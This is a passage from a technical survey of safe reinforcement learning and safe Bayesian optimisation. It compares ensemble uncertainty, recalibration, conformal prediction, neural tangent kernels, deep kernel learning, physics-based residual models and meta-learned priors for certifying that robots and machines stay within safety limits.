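ActSafe and SOOPER use σ in both a safety penalty and an exploration bonus, and both fail when ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction. The safety penalty λ‖σ‖ is then small, so the policy may enter the region where the model is wrong. The exploration bonus is also small, so the learner has little reason to go there deliberately and carefully to correct the model. SBSRL has the same problem because its members then all predict that the same unsafe policy is safe.

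A small ensemble also misjudges σ by chance. Even if five members were independent draws from a Gaussian posterior, their sample standard deviation would be less than a third of the true one at about 2% of inputs. A planner that searches thousands of policies for a high reward and a low penalty is likely to find such inputs. In one of SBSRL's simulated tasks, five members were enough to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles increased the margin but slightly reduced performance.

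The main experiments with these algorithms measure cost and reward, which reveal a calibration error only when it causes a violation. Wendl and colleagues report that their ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice, but the absence of violations is weak evidence for this. If each run had an 11% chance of a violation, 25 independent runs would all avoid one about 5% of the time. Three independent hardware runs would all avoid one about as often even if the chance were 63% per run. SBSRL's 25 runs per task are not independent, because they share one recorded data set and five trained starting models.

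A direct measurement compares the stated coverage with the actual coverage on held-out data. In the GP tests by Fiedler and colleagues, the function left the two-standard-deviation band in 27% of data sets, even with the correct kernel. Their check covered the whole domain, including regions without data, whereas an ensemble's held-out test usually covers only the kind of states the robot has already visited. Even if an ensemble made no errors on 25,000 held-out transitions, the 95% confidence bound on its error rate would be about 0.012%, so a run of 100,000 similar steps could still contain about 12 errors.

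### Recalibration

As and colleagues suggest correcting Bayesian neural networks with a method that Kuleshov and co-authors proposed in 2018. The learner sets some data aside and checks how often the held-out values fall inside the model's intervals. If the nominal 90% interval contains only 70% of them and the errors are Gaussian, the errors are 1.6 times as large as the model predicts, and multiplying σ by 1.6 corrects the intervals. The full method fits a curve that corrects each confidence level separately.

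With enough held-out data, this makes the stated coverage correct on average over inputs like those in the data, but not at each input. In the example above, the correction for the measured interval might be 1.6, but one unit past its edge the ensemble needed a β of 28. A single factor cannot fit both, and the learner has no data to estimate the larger one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any model, without a kernel or a norm bound. The learner computes the score |y − μ(x)|/σ(x) for each of n held-out measurements and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. Let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval μ(x) ± qσ(x) then contains the next measurement with probability at least 1 − α, provided that every ordering of the n + 1 measurements is equally likely (exchangeability).

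The proof works by counting ranks, like the argument about 30 samples above. The guarantee covers one measurement at a time, averaged over inputs. A joint guarantee of 95% over 500 trials requires α = 0.0001, and the formula then gives a finite interval only with at least 9,999 held-out measurements.

Exchangeability fails as soon as the learner explores. The held-out data come from policies the learner has already run, while ActSafe chooses the next policy for its high uncertainty. To restore exchangeability, the learner would need data from the new policy, which it may not run until it has a certificate. Prajapat and colleagues note that such bounds usually become available only after execution, which limits their use in safety-critical settings. Scenario optimisation, a related method that enforces constraints on random samples, assumes that the truth comes from the same distribution as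 the samples.

Online conformal prediction avoids exchangeability by adjusting q after every step. It raises q by η(1 − α) after a miss, when the measurement falls outside the interval, and lowers it by ηα otherwise. If no score ever exceeds b, q can never rise far above b or fall far below zero. The sum of all adjustments is therefore limited, and after T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most

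(b + η)/(ηT).

This bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one the learner chose. With α = 0.01, b = 10 and η = 0.1, it allows a miss rate of 11% over the first 1,000 steps, or 111 misses. Over 100,000 steps, it allows 1.1%.

Because q grows only after a miss, a safe learner needs errors to learn from, and an error at the edge of the safe set may be a crash. The average miss rate can also hide where the misses occur. If 95% of steps are well inside the safe set and produce no misses, an overall rate of 1% is consistent with a rate of 20% at the edge. Setting α = 0 means that q never falls, so the total number of misses is at most about b/η. But an engineer who knows b could start with q = b and have no misses, and b is as hard to know as the β that the ensemble lacked.

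### What each method gives up

The table compares the guarantees, including those of the GP versions. "Joint" refers here to expected cost in every episode.

| Method | Joint safety over the run | Bound available before the trial | Valid away from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe and SOOPER with a GP, as in the theorems | yes | yes, but the penalty may prevent exploration | yes, if the kernel and B are right |
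| SBSRL with the theorem's number of samples | yes | yes, but too many samples to compute | yes, if the kernel and B are right |
| SBSRL with 30 GP samples | not proved | no | not proved |
| Any of the three with an ensemble | not proved | no | no |
| Recalibrated ensemble | no | yes, on average over similar data | no |
| Conformal prediction | only with a very small α | yes, for exchangeable data | no |
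| Online conformal prediction | no, only a long-run rate of misses | yes, for the average | only on average over the steps taken |

An engineer can keep the speed of networks without relying on their uncertainty estimates. In LoSBO, the GP's multiplier affects only which certified setting the learner tries next. In a larger system, an ensemble could similarly propose policies, while a separate test with a proof determines whether the robot may run them. SOOPER is nearly built this way, switching to a prior policy when the test fails, but its test uses the ensemble's σ. Replacing that σ with a proved bound would bring back the GP's poor scaling with the dimension of the state and control, unless the engineer can build the bound from the network itself, by treating it as a kernel, or from a good physical model.

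## Neural tangent kernels and deep kernel learning

Nobody has proved that an ensemble's error margins are right, but researchers have proved error bounds for kernel methods and have connected neural networks to kernels in two ways. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes a very wide network as a Gaussian process (GP) whose kernel is fixed before training. Deep kernel learning keeps an ordinary GP and uses a network to compute its inputs.

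### From a wide network to a fixed kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the random weights it starts with. Close to θ₀, the output is almost linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. This approximation holds after training only if the weights have hardly moved. In a wide network each neuron has to change very little, because many neurons contribute to the output. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, prove that a sufficiently wide network with m neurons per layer moves its weights by at most 2√(t/(mλ)) in total after t measurements. Four times the width therefore halves the movement.

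Training then becomes a linear problem. Zhou and colleagues start the network with an output of zero and add a penalty of mλ|θ − θ₀|²/2 to the squared error. With the features z(x) = g(x)/√m and the rescaled weights w = √m(θ − θ₀), the training loss is

½ Σ (z(xᵢ)ᵀw − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)|w|².

This is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and its prediction is exactly the GP's posterior mean for the kernel

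k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)/m.

The kernel averages over many random neurons, so as m grows it approaches a limit that depends only on the network's architecture. That limit is the NTK. For one hidden layer of rectified linear units and inputs of length 1 at an angle φ to each other, it is

k = (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ) / 2π,

scaled so that k = 1 at φ = 0. Its value is 0.96 at 10 degrees, 0.47 at 60 and 0.16 at 90. Near zero the kernel falls in a straight line, whereas the squared exponential kernel has a rounded top, so the NTK allows much rougher functions. With the valid multiplier of 6.26 from the one-gain example, one trial certifies inputs up to 6 degrees away. A squared exponential kernel with the same curvature but no kink would certify 12 degrees.

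### A confidence bound for a network

Because training amounts to GP regression, a network can use the GP's confidence bound. Zhou and colleagues did this in NeuralUCB, an algorithm for contextual bandits, in which the learner gets a new list of options in every round, each described by a vector x. NeuralUCB trains a network on all rewards so far and picks the option with the highest value of

f(x; θ) + γ √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x)/m), where Z = λI + Σ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ/m.

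Here g is the gradient at the current weights. The square root equals the GP's σ(x) up to a factor of √λ. A safe learner would subtract the term instead of adding it.

The proof first shows that, if the network is wide enough, some weights θ* make the linear formula match the true reward exactly at every option in a finite list. It then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, θ* lies in a known ellipsoid around the trained weights in all T rounds, even though the learner chooses its own data. A safe learner needs this joint guarantee, but here it covers only the options in the list. For an infinitely wide, fully trained network, the multiplier reduces to the determinant formula for an exact GP, with a constant S in place of the norm bound B.

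Zhou and colleagues write that they assume only that the reward function is bounded, but the engineer has to supply S, a norm bound for the tangent kernel that is as hard to justify as B. S must be at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), where h lists the true rewards of all options and H is their tangent kernel matrix.

### The widths in the proofs and in the experiments

The proof requires a width m of at least

C · T⁷ · λ⁻⁷ · L²¹ · (log m)³,

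where L is the number of layers and C an unspecified constant. With C = 1, λ = 1 and two layers, a run of 100 trials needs about 10²⁵ neurons per layer, and the 10,000 rounds of the synthetic tests need about 10⁴⁰. The network in those tests had 20 neurons and 420 weights. On four classification data sets it had 100 neurons. Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote that their bound on the width is probably not tight and that they chose smaller networks than the theory suggests.

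The full formula for γ contains correction terms that shrink only like m^(−1/6). At a width of 100 and after 100 trials, these terms alone come to about 5 × 10⁷ if all constants are 1, so a safe learner that used the proved γ would never explore beyond its seed set. The experiments instead used a constant γ, the best of four values tried between 0.01 and 10.

Computation is also a problem, because Z has one row per weight. The network for handwritten digits has about 784,000 weights, so Z would take up 4.9 TB, and Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only its diagonal. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) computes confidence bounds for the last layer only, which needs a far smaller matrix. Even this smaller matrix can be intractable for large networks, according to *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023).

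NeuralUCB had lower regret than its competitors on most tasks. It also beat a variant that kept the gradient features fixed at the initial weights, the version closest to the theory. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a trained network predicts better than the tangent kernel's fixed features. The advantage thus seems to come from features that change during training, but the proof assumes a network so wide that its features can't change.

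### The tangent kernel with ten inputs

A learner can avoid the width condition by running an ordinary GP with the limiting kernel. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) analyses this algorithm as NTK-UCB before turning to finite networks. With this kernel, the certificate is as good as for any other kernel with a known B, but the learner again has to factorise a T × T matrix, and the kernel's features can't adapt to the data.

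Neural tangent kernels also have the dimension problem. Kassraie and Krause prove that, for rectified linear units, the information gain γ_T grows at most like T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithms. A Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the roughest in common use, has the same rate on the surface of a sphere. The table gives the values for T = 1,000 without constants. Its last column shows how much more data is needed to halve the interval in non-adaptive batches.

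| Inputs d | γ_T | Rough half-width γ_T/√T | Data needed to halve the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1.0 | 16 times as much |
| 3 | 100 | 3.2 | 64 times |
| 5 | 251 | 7.9 | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 501 | 15.8 | about a million times |

The Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 had a γ_T of 100 at d = 10. The 501 figure exceeds the ceiling of 347 for 1,000 measurements, so the rate gives no useful limit at this dimension. With more than two inputs, γ_T/√T grows with T. Smoother activation functions give smoother kernels and a smaller γ_T.

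NeuralUCB's regret bound is proportional to γ_T√T. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) points out that this bound is generally trivial for d > 1, because it grows faster than T. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that it can grow linearly in T. Kassraie and Krause fix the bound with a variant that keeps β constant. This variant needs the rewards to be independent given the inputs, so the learner has to sort its data into groups. A safe learner would face the difficulty described for batch methods, since earlier scores decide which inputs it may try.

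Related optimisation algorithms rest on similar theory but have no safety limit. *NeuralBO* (Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta, 2023) proves a regret bound using the tangent kernel. *PINN-BO* (2024) adds physical equations to the network's training, and its analysis assumes infinite width and a known norm bound.

*Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds constraints to policy learning. The engineer prescribes what the policy should do in certain states, and the learner uses the tangent kernel to compute training targets that lead the network to the prescribed values. The method was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Its safety depends on well-chosen constraints and successful optimisation, and it provides no confidence bound on unknown dynamics.

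*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a barrier function in an RKHS together with the policy. The paper reports a safety probability for the learned policy on simulated control and locomotion tasks. The barrier function improves as data arrive, so the guarantee is weakest early in learning, when it matters most for safe exploration.

### A network that chooses the GP's inputs

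Deep kernel learning starts from an ordinary kernel k_base and a network g_w that maps an input x to a few features:

k(x, x′) = k_base(g_w(x), g_w(x′)).

The GP formulas stay the same. The learner usually picks the weights w as it would pick a length-scale, by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data.

If the unknown function depends only on the features, γ_T is much smaller. For 1,000 measurements and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, it is about 7 with two features, compared with 100 for ten raw inputs. The features can also relate distant inputs to each other. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives an example in which the function contains the term sin(x₁ + x₂). A squared exponential kernel relates only nearby points, while the network can learn that this term has the same value at all points with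 the same sum.

The GP still takes T³ operations, but Reed and colleagues train the network on all the data and give the GP only a small subset. For a simulated car with five state variables, they used 50,000 transitions per action for the network and 250 for the GP, which cuts the factorisation time by a factor of 8 million. The table shows the largest prediction error and the largest predicted standard deviation over 100,000 test points, both combined over all state variables.

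| System | Plain GP: error / uncertainty | Network trained on the GP's subset only | Network trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 state variables | 0.68 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| 3 state variables | 1.85 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| 5 state variables | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.18 |

With the same 250 points, the deep kernel reduced the largest error on the five-dimensional system by a factor of 3 and the uncertainty by a factor of 4. The plain GP was not well calibrated either, since its worst error on the three-dimensional system was at least 3.5 times its standard deviation.

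### Control with a deep kernel

Reed and colleagues used these models to compute controllers with a stated probability of success. They divided the state space into cells and bounded the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell under each action. They then searched for the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of completing a task, such as overtaking a parked car.

The first pass on a car with three state variables took 4,876 minutes with a plain GP and 434 with a deep kernel, 419 of which were spent bounding the network's output. After the cells were refined, the deep-kernel strategy was guaranteed to succeed with at least 95% probability from 43% of the state space, compared with 37% for the plain GP. The deep kernel reached 44% on the five-dimensional car, which the plain GP could not handle. The deep-kernel method still has to divide the full state space into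 cells, about 43,000 in five dimensions.

The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are drawn from the GP with the deep kernel. It also assumes, as ActSafe's planner does, that the model error is independent from one step to the next. The data were independent samples collected in advance, so the method did not explore.

The deep kernel was badly overconfident for one of the four actions in the two-dimensional system. Only 21% of its predictions had the true value within two standard deviations, where about 95% should. Adding a layer or changing the training settings raised this above 95%. Reed and colleagues could test the model anywhere because they knew the true dynamics, but an engineer working on a real machine would have test data only from places already known to be safe.

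*Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II* (2024) uses a deep kernel to tune the lenses of an electron microscope and updates the network's weights as measurements arrive. The kernel therefore changes during the run, so a norm bound stated for the first kernel does not bound the norm under later ones.

### How a deep kernel certifies an unsafe setting

The proof of the confidence bound requires a kernel chosen before the learner sees the noise. If the learner fits the features to the scores, the features also fit the noise, and the formula for β doesn't account for that.

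The features can also merge inputs that differ in safety, as the two-gain example from the section on additive kernels shows. The safety margin was 1.5 − ab/3, and the trials at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all scored 1.5. A network trained on these scores may map every setting to the same feature, since that fits the data perfectly. The GP then treats the three trials as repeated measurements of one setting and predicts 1.495 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.058. With B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a multiplier of 6.4 and a lower bound of 1.1 at (3, 3), where the true margin is −1.5. The additive kernel also gave a positive lower bound there, but it was only 0.21.

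Training by marginal likelihood encourages this collapse because the three scores are about 500 times more probable under the collapsed kernel than under a squared exponential kernel on the raw gains.

### Overfitting and the dispute over its cause

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, studied this effect on standard data sets. The log marginal likelihood is

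−½ ln det(K + λI) − ½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y + constant.

The last term before the constant measures how well the model fits the data, and the determinant penalises complexity, which many researchers had expected to prevent overfitting. Ober and colleagues prove that if the learner also fits the prior variance and the noise, the data-fit term equals −T/2 at the optimum for any kernel. Only the determinant term can then differ between models, and it becomes smaller when the kernel correlates all the points.

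On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, the deep kernel tested by Ober and colleagues treated all inputs as almost perfectly correlated. Its predictions were jagged and very inaccurate outside the data, and it overfitted more than an ordinary network with the same layers. On a task of predicting age from 23,708 photographs of faces, a pretrained deep kernel had an error of 0.04 on the training images and 0.38 on new ones. Doubling the batch size, the number of images per training step, improved the marginal likelihood but made the predicted probabilities on new images worse, lowering the average log-likelihood from −4.7 to −10.4. They conclude that deep kernels often work in practice because small random batches limit overfitting, not because of the marginal likelihood.

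Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They point out that the best prior variance depends on the kernel and the data, so a data-fit term remains inside the determinant. They argue that otherwise ordinary GPs would always end up with extremely long length-scales. They agree that results are sensitive to training details.

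Their argument is algebraically correct, but it gives a safe learner little protection because the data-fit term counteracts collapse only if the measured scores differ. In the two-gain example, a fourth trial at (3, 3) with a score of −1.5 would lower the collapsed kernel's log marginal likelihood by more than 300 and rule that kernel out, but the trial would itself be the violation the certificate should prevent.

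### What the remedies restore

Averaging over many plausible sets of weights, instead of choosing one, solved the overfitting in Ober and colleagues' one-dimensional test. Its uncertainty away from the data was even larger than an ordinary GP's. On the face images, an approximate version reduced the error on new images to 0.16 and raised the log-likelihood to 0.42. The predictions are better calibrated, but the guarantee would depend on the prior over the weights, and the exact sampling method doesn't scale to large data sets.

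Distance-preserving layers prevent collapse. One common design computes x + r(x) in each layer and limits how fast r can change. If r changes by at most half as much as its input, each layer shrinks distances by at most a factor of 2, and three layers shrink them by at most a factor of 8. Different inputs then never share the same features, and the GP's uncertainty grows again away from the data. But with three layers, a certified reach of 0.21 length-scales in the features could still correspond to 1.7 in the original inputs. Ober and colleagues note that such networks need hyperparameters tuned on held-out data.

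These layers also generally prevent the network from reducing the dimension. A continuous map from a full ten-dimensional region to two features must map some different inputs to the same point. A distance-preserving network therefore needs at least ten features, and γ_T grows as it would for a ten-dimensional input. The same limit applies to HdSafeBO's embedding. Fewer features can be enough for data that vary in only a few ways, such as camera images of a robot with two joints.

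Freezing the network after offline training restores the fixed kernel. Ober and colleagues found that a frozen network did not overfit on 5,000 images of digits, although its results on faces varied a lot between runs. The offline data can also come from related earlier tasks. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reviews this approach. The confidence proof requires the GP to use only measurements that the network was not trained on. Reed and colleagues froze their network but drew the GP's points from its training data, so their kernel was not independent of the noise. They could have set aside 250 of their 50,000 transitions for the GP with almost no loss of training data.

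A frozen network can still have merged a safe and an unsafe setting during offline training. The true function then has infinite norm under the deep kernel, and no B is valid. An engineer could instead assume that some function of the features, with norm at most B, stays within ε of the true one. As with the discarded waves in DTF-GP, the bound becomes

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ε + (β + ε√(T/λ)) σ(x).

At the noise level of the one-gain example, ε = 0.05 adds 5 to the multiplier after 100 measurements. In the collapsed two-gain example, ε has to be at least 1.5, half the difference between the largest and smallest margins, and the learner would then correctly avoid (3, 3). The engineer can't determine ε from data in the safe set and has to derive it from knowledge of the machine.

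## Physics models, residuals and meta-learned priors

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it. Someone who builds a quadrotor knows its mass and the laws of rigid-body motion, and someone who tunes a motor has usually tuned similar ones. Both kinds of knowledge can narrow the confidence bounds before the first trial, but the certificate then depends on the physics model being nearly right or on the new machine resembling the old ones.

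### Learning only what the physics leaves out

Residual learning splits the next state into two parts:

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u).

The engineer writes down a model h from physics, and the learner models only the residual g. It subtracts h from every measurement, fits a GP to the residuals and adds h back to each prediction. This is the same as using a GP whose prior mean is h instead of zero. In parameter tuning, h can be a simulation's predicted score for each setting. The pendulum test of DTF-GP also used such a split, with a linear model as h.

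The GP's standard deviation σ does not depend on h, so it stays the same if the kernel does. The norm bound B shrinks because it now limits g instead of the whole function. In the one-gain example, B was 3 and the first trial certified gains from 1.8 to 2.2. Suppose a simulation of the machine predicts the score and the engineer can justify a norm bound of 0.3 for its error. The error then never exceeds 0.3, so the learner may try every gain with a predicted score of at least 0.3 before it has any data.

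Measurements improve on the physics model's guarantee of 0.3 only if the engineer also lowers the prior variance. The noise part of the multiplier, 3.26 after one trial, does not depend on B, so with a prior standard deviation of 1 the GP's interval is much wider than 0.3 at untested gains. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the residual has norm 1 under the new kernel, and the interval's half-width at a tested gain is 0.37 after one trial, 0.27 after two and 0.20 after four. A single noisy score therefore does not improve on the physics model's guarantee.

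Lipschitz-only methods gain even more. In the cruise control example, overshoot could vary by up to 8 km/h per unit of distance, so a test drive with a margin of 2 km/h certified settings up to 0.25 away. Suppose a car model explains most of the overshoot, and its error varies by at most 2 km/h per unit of distance. The same drive then certifies every setting up to a distance of 1 where the model predicts no more overshoot than at the tested one. With ten gains, a ball of radius 1 around the centre covers about three quarters of the domain, whereas a ball of radius 0.25 covers two millionths.

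### Fewer inputs: the quadrotor's drag

A physics model can also reduce the number of inputs to the functions that must be learned. A quadrotor's full dynamics consist of twelve functions of sixteen inputs. If the engineer trusts the rigid-body equations and only the air drag is unknown, the learner needs just three functions of three inputs, because drag is a force with three components and in still air depends mainly on the three velocities along the drone's own axes. The table uses the rates for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, without constants.

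| | Full dynamics | Drag only |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs d | 16 | 3 |
| γ_T for T = 1,000 | about 190 | about 13 |
| Rough half-width γ_T/√T, T = 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.42 |
| Rough half-width, T = 1,000,000 | 37 | 0.18 |
| Cells one length-scale wide, domain five wide | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 125 |
| Joint guarantee if each function has δ = 0.05 | 40% | 85% |

The rough half-width now shrinks with more data because d is below 2ν.

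Leaving out an input is a strong assumption. Close to the ground, the rotors' own airflow changes the forces on the drone, so the residual also depends on height. A GP on the three velocities ignores height, so after a thousand measurements at two metres it gives the same uncertainty for the forces at ten centimetres. The true residual is not a function of the velocities alone, so no value of B is valid. Adding height as a fourth input raises γ_T from 13 to about 22, a small enough increase that an engineer who is unsure whether height matters can reasonably include it.

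Physical knowledge can also be built into the kernel. If the drone's drag is a weighted sum of a few known terms, such as the velocity and its square, a kernel built from those terms leaves only the weights to learn, and γ_T grows only like log T. But the certificate no longer holds if the real drag includes a term missing from the kernel.

A less risky choice is to build in a known resting point. If g is zero at the target, which we place at x = 0, the engineer can use

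k₀(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, 0) k(0, x′) / k(0, 0).

This is the GP's covariance after a noise-free measurement at the target. For a squared exponential kernel, the prior standard deviation at x is at most |x|/ℓ, so the error bound shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target. This is necessary because the error allowed by the Lyapunov test shrinks in the same way. For the upright pendulum, the allowed error is about 3% of the distance, so a residual that depends only on the state and has B below 0.03ℓ never makes the test fail, however close the state is to the target.

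A good physics model doesn't shrink the Lyapunov grid, however, because the quadrotor still has twelve state variables. σ varies only with the velocities, so software could compute it once for each of 10⁶ velocity values and then look it up. Even then, a single operation at each of the 10²⁴ grid points would take about 300,000 years on the processor assumed earlier.

### A linear model with an online residual

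Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, avoid a search over all states during control. Their h is a linear model of an industrial process near its operating point, which engineers often have. A GP learns the residual g(x) while the process runs, and V is the quadratic Lyapunov function of a standard controller for the linear model. At each step, the software looks for the control u closest to that controller's choice for which

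∇V · (Ax + Bu + μ(x)) + βσ(x)|∇V| + κV(x) ≤ s.

Here A and B are the matrices of the linear model, ∇V is the gradient of V, and κ sets how fast V should fall. The variable s is normally zero, but when no control meets the condition, it allows the software to return one anyway, at a high penalty. Because g does not depend on u, the condition is linear in u, and the computer can solve the problem quickly at every step.

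Tonini and colleagues state that a system starting in the set of states where the condition can hold with s = 0 stays there with high probability. Their proof sketch shows only that V falls, which keeps the system inside a level set of V. The next state may still be one where no control passes, because σ is large there or a valve is fully open. The argument works for a level set in which every state has a control that passes, and finding such a set requires checking all its states. The guarantee also covers all steps together only if their failure probabilities add up to at most δ. Tonini and colleagues list the lack of an explicit account of cumulative risk as a limitation.

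The first test was a simulated system with two state variables whose residual is the square of one of them. Over twelve rounds, the number of measurements grew from 100 to 3,400, the certified set grew by 28%, and the system never violated a constraint. In the first three rounds, however, the GP's 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test values. Tonini and colleagues report one multiplier, β = 2.54, for all twelve rounds, although the formula they cite gives a value that grows with the information gain.

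They also compared kernels for this residual. The 95% intervals covered 34% of the test values with a squared exponential kernel and 75% with a Matérn kernel (ν = 2.5). A quadratic polynomial kernel, which has exactly the right form, covered all of them with almost no error. Sparse GPs with 20 to 40 inducing points covered between 5% and 15%. The squared exponential kernel's typical error was 0.23, while an interval with β = 2.54 would extend only 0.11 to each side on average. Runs without violations under such intervals are weak evidence for the certificate, since the system may have stayed well away from its safety limits.

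The second test simulated a process with three connected tanks and three valves, in which each water level had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level dipped to 44.8% without the safety condition, but the levels stayed in range with it over five rounds, for about 2,000 seconds. The quadratic kernel that had been perfect in the first test had the largest error of all kernels in the first tank, about seven times that of the best.

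This process violates the paper's assumption that the residual depends only on the state. The outflow of a tank is proportional to the valve opening times the square root of the water level, and a linear model can't represent that product. For a nominal level of 0.22 m and a nominally half-open valve, fully opening the valve at the lowest permitted level, 0.12 m, changes the residual by about eight times as much as the level alone does. The GP's only inputs are the levels, so it has to treat the valve's effect as noise. Including the valves would increase the number of inputs from three to six and make the condition nonlinear in u.

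### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

Without a physics model, the engineer still has to choose a length-scale and a prior variance. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) choose them using data from related tasks, such as earlier tuning runs on the same robot under other conditions. Their method, SaMBO, first finds a cautious plain GP and then trains a more informative prior that stays close to it.

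To test a pair of length-scale and variance, the software takes each earlier run, fits the GP to the first t measurements and predicts the rest, for every t. For each of 20 confidence levels from 80% to 100%, it checks whether the GP's confidence intervals contain at least that share of the remaining measurements. The calibration score is the fraction of these checks that pass, and the sharpness score is the GP's average standard deviation on the same predictions. The software looks for the pair with the lowest sharpness score among those with a calibration score of 1.

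A score of 1 requires every check to pass, which is stricter than calibration. When only one measurement remains, it must lie inside the 80% interval. A perfectly calibrated model would miss it one time in five, so with 20 earlier tasks it would pass this check on all of them only about 1% of the time. The search therefore picks wider intervals than a calibrated model's, which gives the learner a safety margin.

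Testing a pair is slow, because 20 tasks with 400 measurements each require 7,980 fits. The search can skip many pairs because both scores rise with the variance and fall with the length-scale. If a pair passes, the search skips every pair with a shorter length-scale and a larger variance, since those also pass but are less sharp. If a pair fails, it skips every pair with a longer length-scale and a smaller variance, since those fail too. Locating the best pair to within an eighth of the search range takes at most 27 tests, compared with 81 on a grid. The fall in the calibration score with the length-scale is only an observation, which holds in almost all cases if the prior variance is at least as large as the variance of the data.

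The second stage uses a meta-learner called F-PACOH, which Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, developed because earlier meta-learners were often grossly overconfident. Neural networks with weights θ supply the prior mean and the kernel. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ −(1/Tᵢ) ln Zᵢ(θ) + (1/√n + 1/(nTᵢ)) · KL(θ) ],

where n is the number of earlier tasks, Tᵢ is the number of measurements in task i, and Zᵢ(θ) is the marginal likelihood of its data. KL(θ) measures how far the learned prior is from the cautious plain GP. To compute it, the software draws random points from the whole domain and compares the two priors' distributions of function values there. In regions without earlier data, only this term matters, so the learned prior falls back to the plain GP.

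The penalty also counteracts the collapse of deep kernels described in the previous section. For two settings that the plain GP treats as unrelated, a learned correlation of r adds −½ ln(1 − r²) to the penalty. This is 2.0 for r = 0.99 and infinite for r = 1, so the network can't merge the two settings completely. But with 20 tasks the penalty's weight is only about 0.22, so the network can still learn a correlation of 0.99 if the earlier data favour it. The weight depends almost entirely on the number of tasks, not the number of measurements per task, and it halves when there are four times as many tasks.

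### Results on a precision motion system

Rothfuss and colleagues tuned three gains of a motion axis used to inspect silicon wafers, first in simulation and then on the real machine. They aimed for a small position error and counted a trial as safe if vibration stayed below a limit. Each task used a different step size, from 10 µm to 10 mm. They learned the prior from 20 earlier tasks with 400 measurements each, collected by running SafeOpt with conservative kernel settings.

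The researchers combined the learned prior with SafeOpt and with GoOSE, an algorithm that enlarges the safe set only in the direction of the most promising setting. Both versions found good gains faster than the same algorithms with a plain GP, and no method broke the safety limit. The plain GPs already used the length-scales and variances from the calibration search, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the second stage. In simulation, they ran GoOSE for 200 trials with each of many pairs of length-scale and variance. No violations occurred with any pair that had a calibration score of 1.

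Learning the prior takes 8,000 earlier trials, which is a lot if it speeds up only one run of about 200. The method is better suited to a manufacturer that tunes many similar machines or already has the data.

The evidence on safety is limited by the number of new tasks (at least four, with five runs each), because runs on the same task resemble each other. A method that failed on half of all tasks would still get through four independent ones without a failure about 6% of the time. The safety rule also uses a confidence level for each input separately, so it aims at per-step safety. The vibration limit applies to the largest value over a range of frequencies, a function that Rothfuss and colleagues call highly non-smooth. Its kinks mean that no B is valid, as with the combined constraint at the proton accelerator.

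### What earlier tasks can guarantee

Earlier tasks could in principle provide a joint guarantee without a norm bound. For each earlier task, let the score be the smallest multiplier with which the GP's intervals would have contained the whole function throughout the run. Suppose there are 20 earlier tasks and the new task's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 21. It then exceeds all the earlier scores with probability 1/21, so the largest earlier score is a valid multiplier for the entire run with about 95% probability. A 99% guarantee requires 99 earlier tasks. This is conformal prediction applied to whole tasks instead of single measurements, so the guarantee holds even though the learner chooses its own data within a task.

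The argument has two conditions that are hard to meet. The tasks must be exchangeable, but an engineer who picks step sizes from 10 µm to 10 mm has not drawn them at random, and a new step of 20 mm lies outside their range. The engineer must also know each earlier function over the whole domain, but Rothfuss and colleagues' data contain only settings that turned out to be safe, as real records would. If the vibration rises steeply just beyond the limit, no earlier run records the rise, and a kernel can pass every calibration check without allowing for it. The learned prior then certifies settings beyond any that the cautious runs tested.

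Rothfuss and colleagues warn that their method may fail to ensure safety if there is too little earlier data or if the earlier tasks differ systematically from the new one. They also doubt that it solves the problem of high dimensionality, and they do not believe any method can do so safely without a further assumption, such as a low-dimensional subspace. In 2022, they knew of no safe Bayesian optimisation method that had succeeded on a high-dimensional problem with a safety constraint.

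### Simulators and shared data

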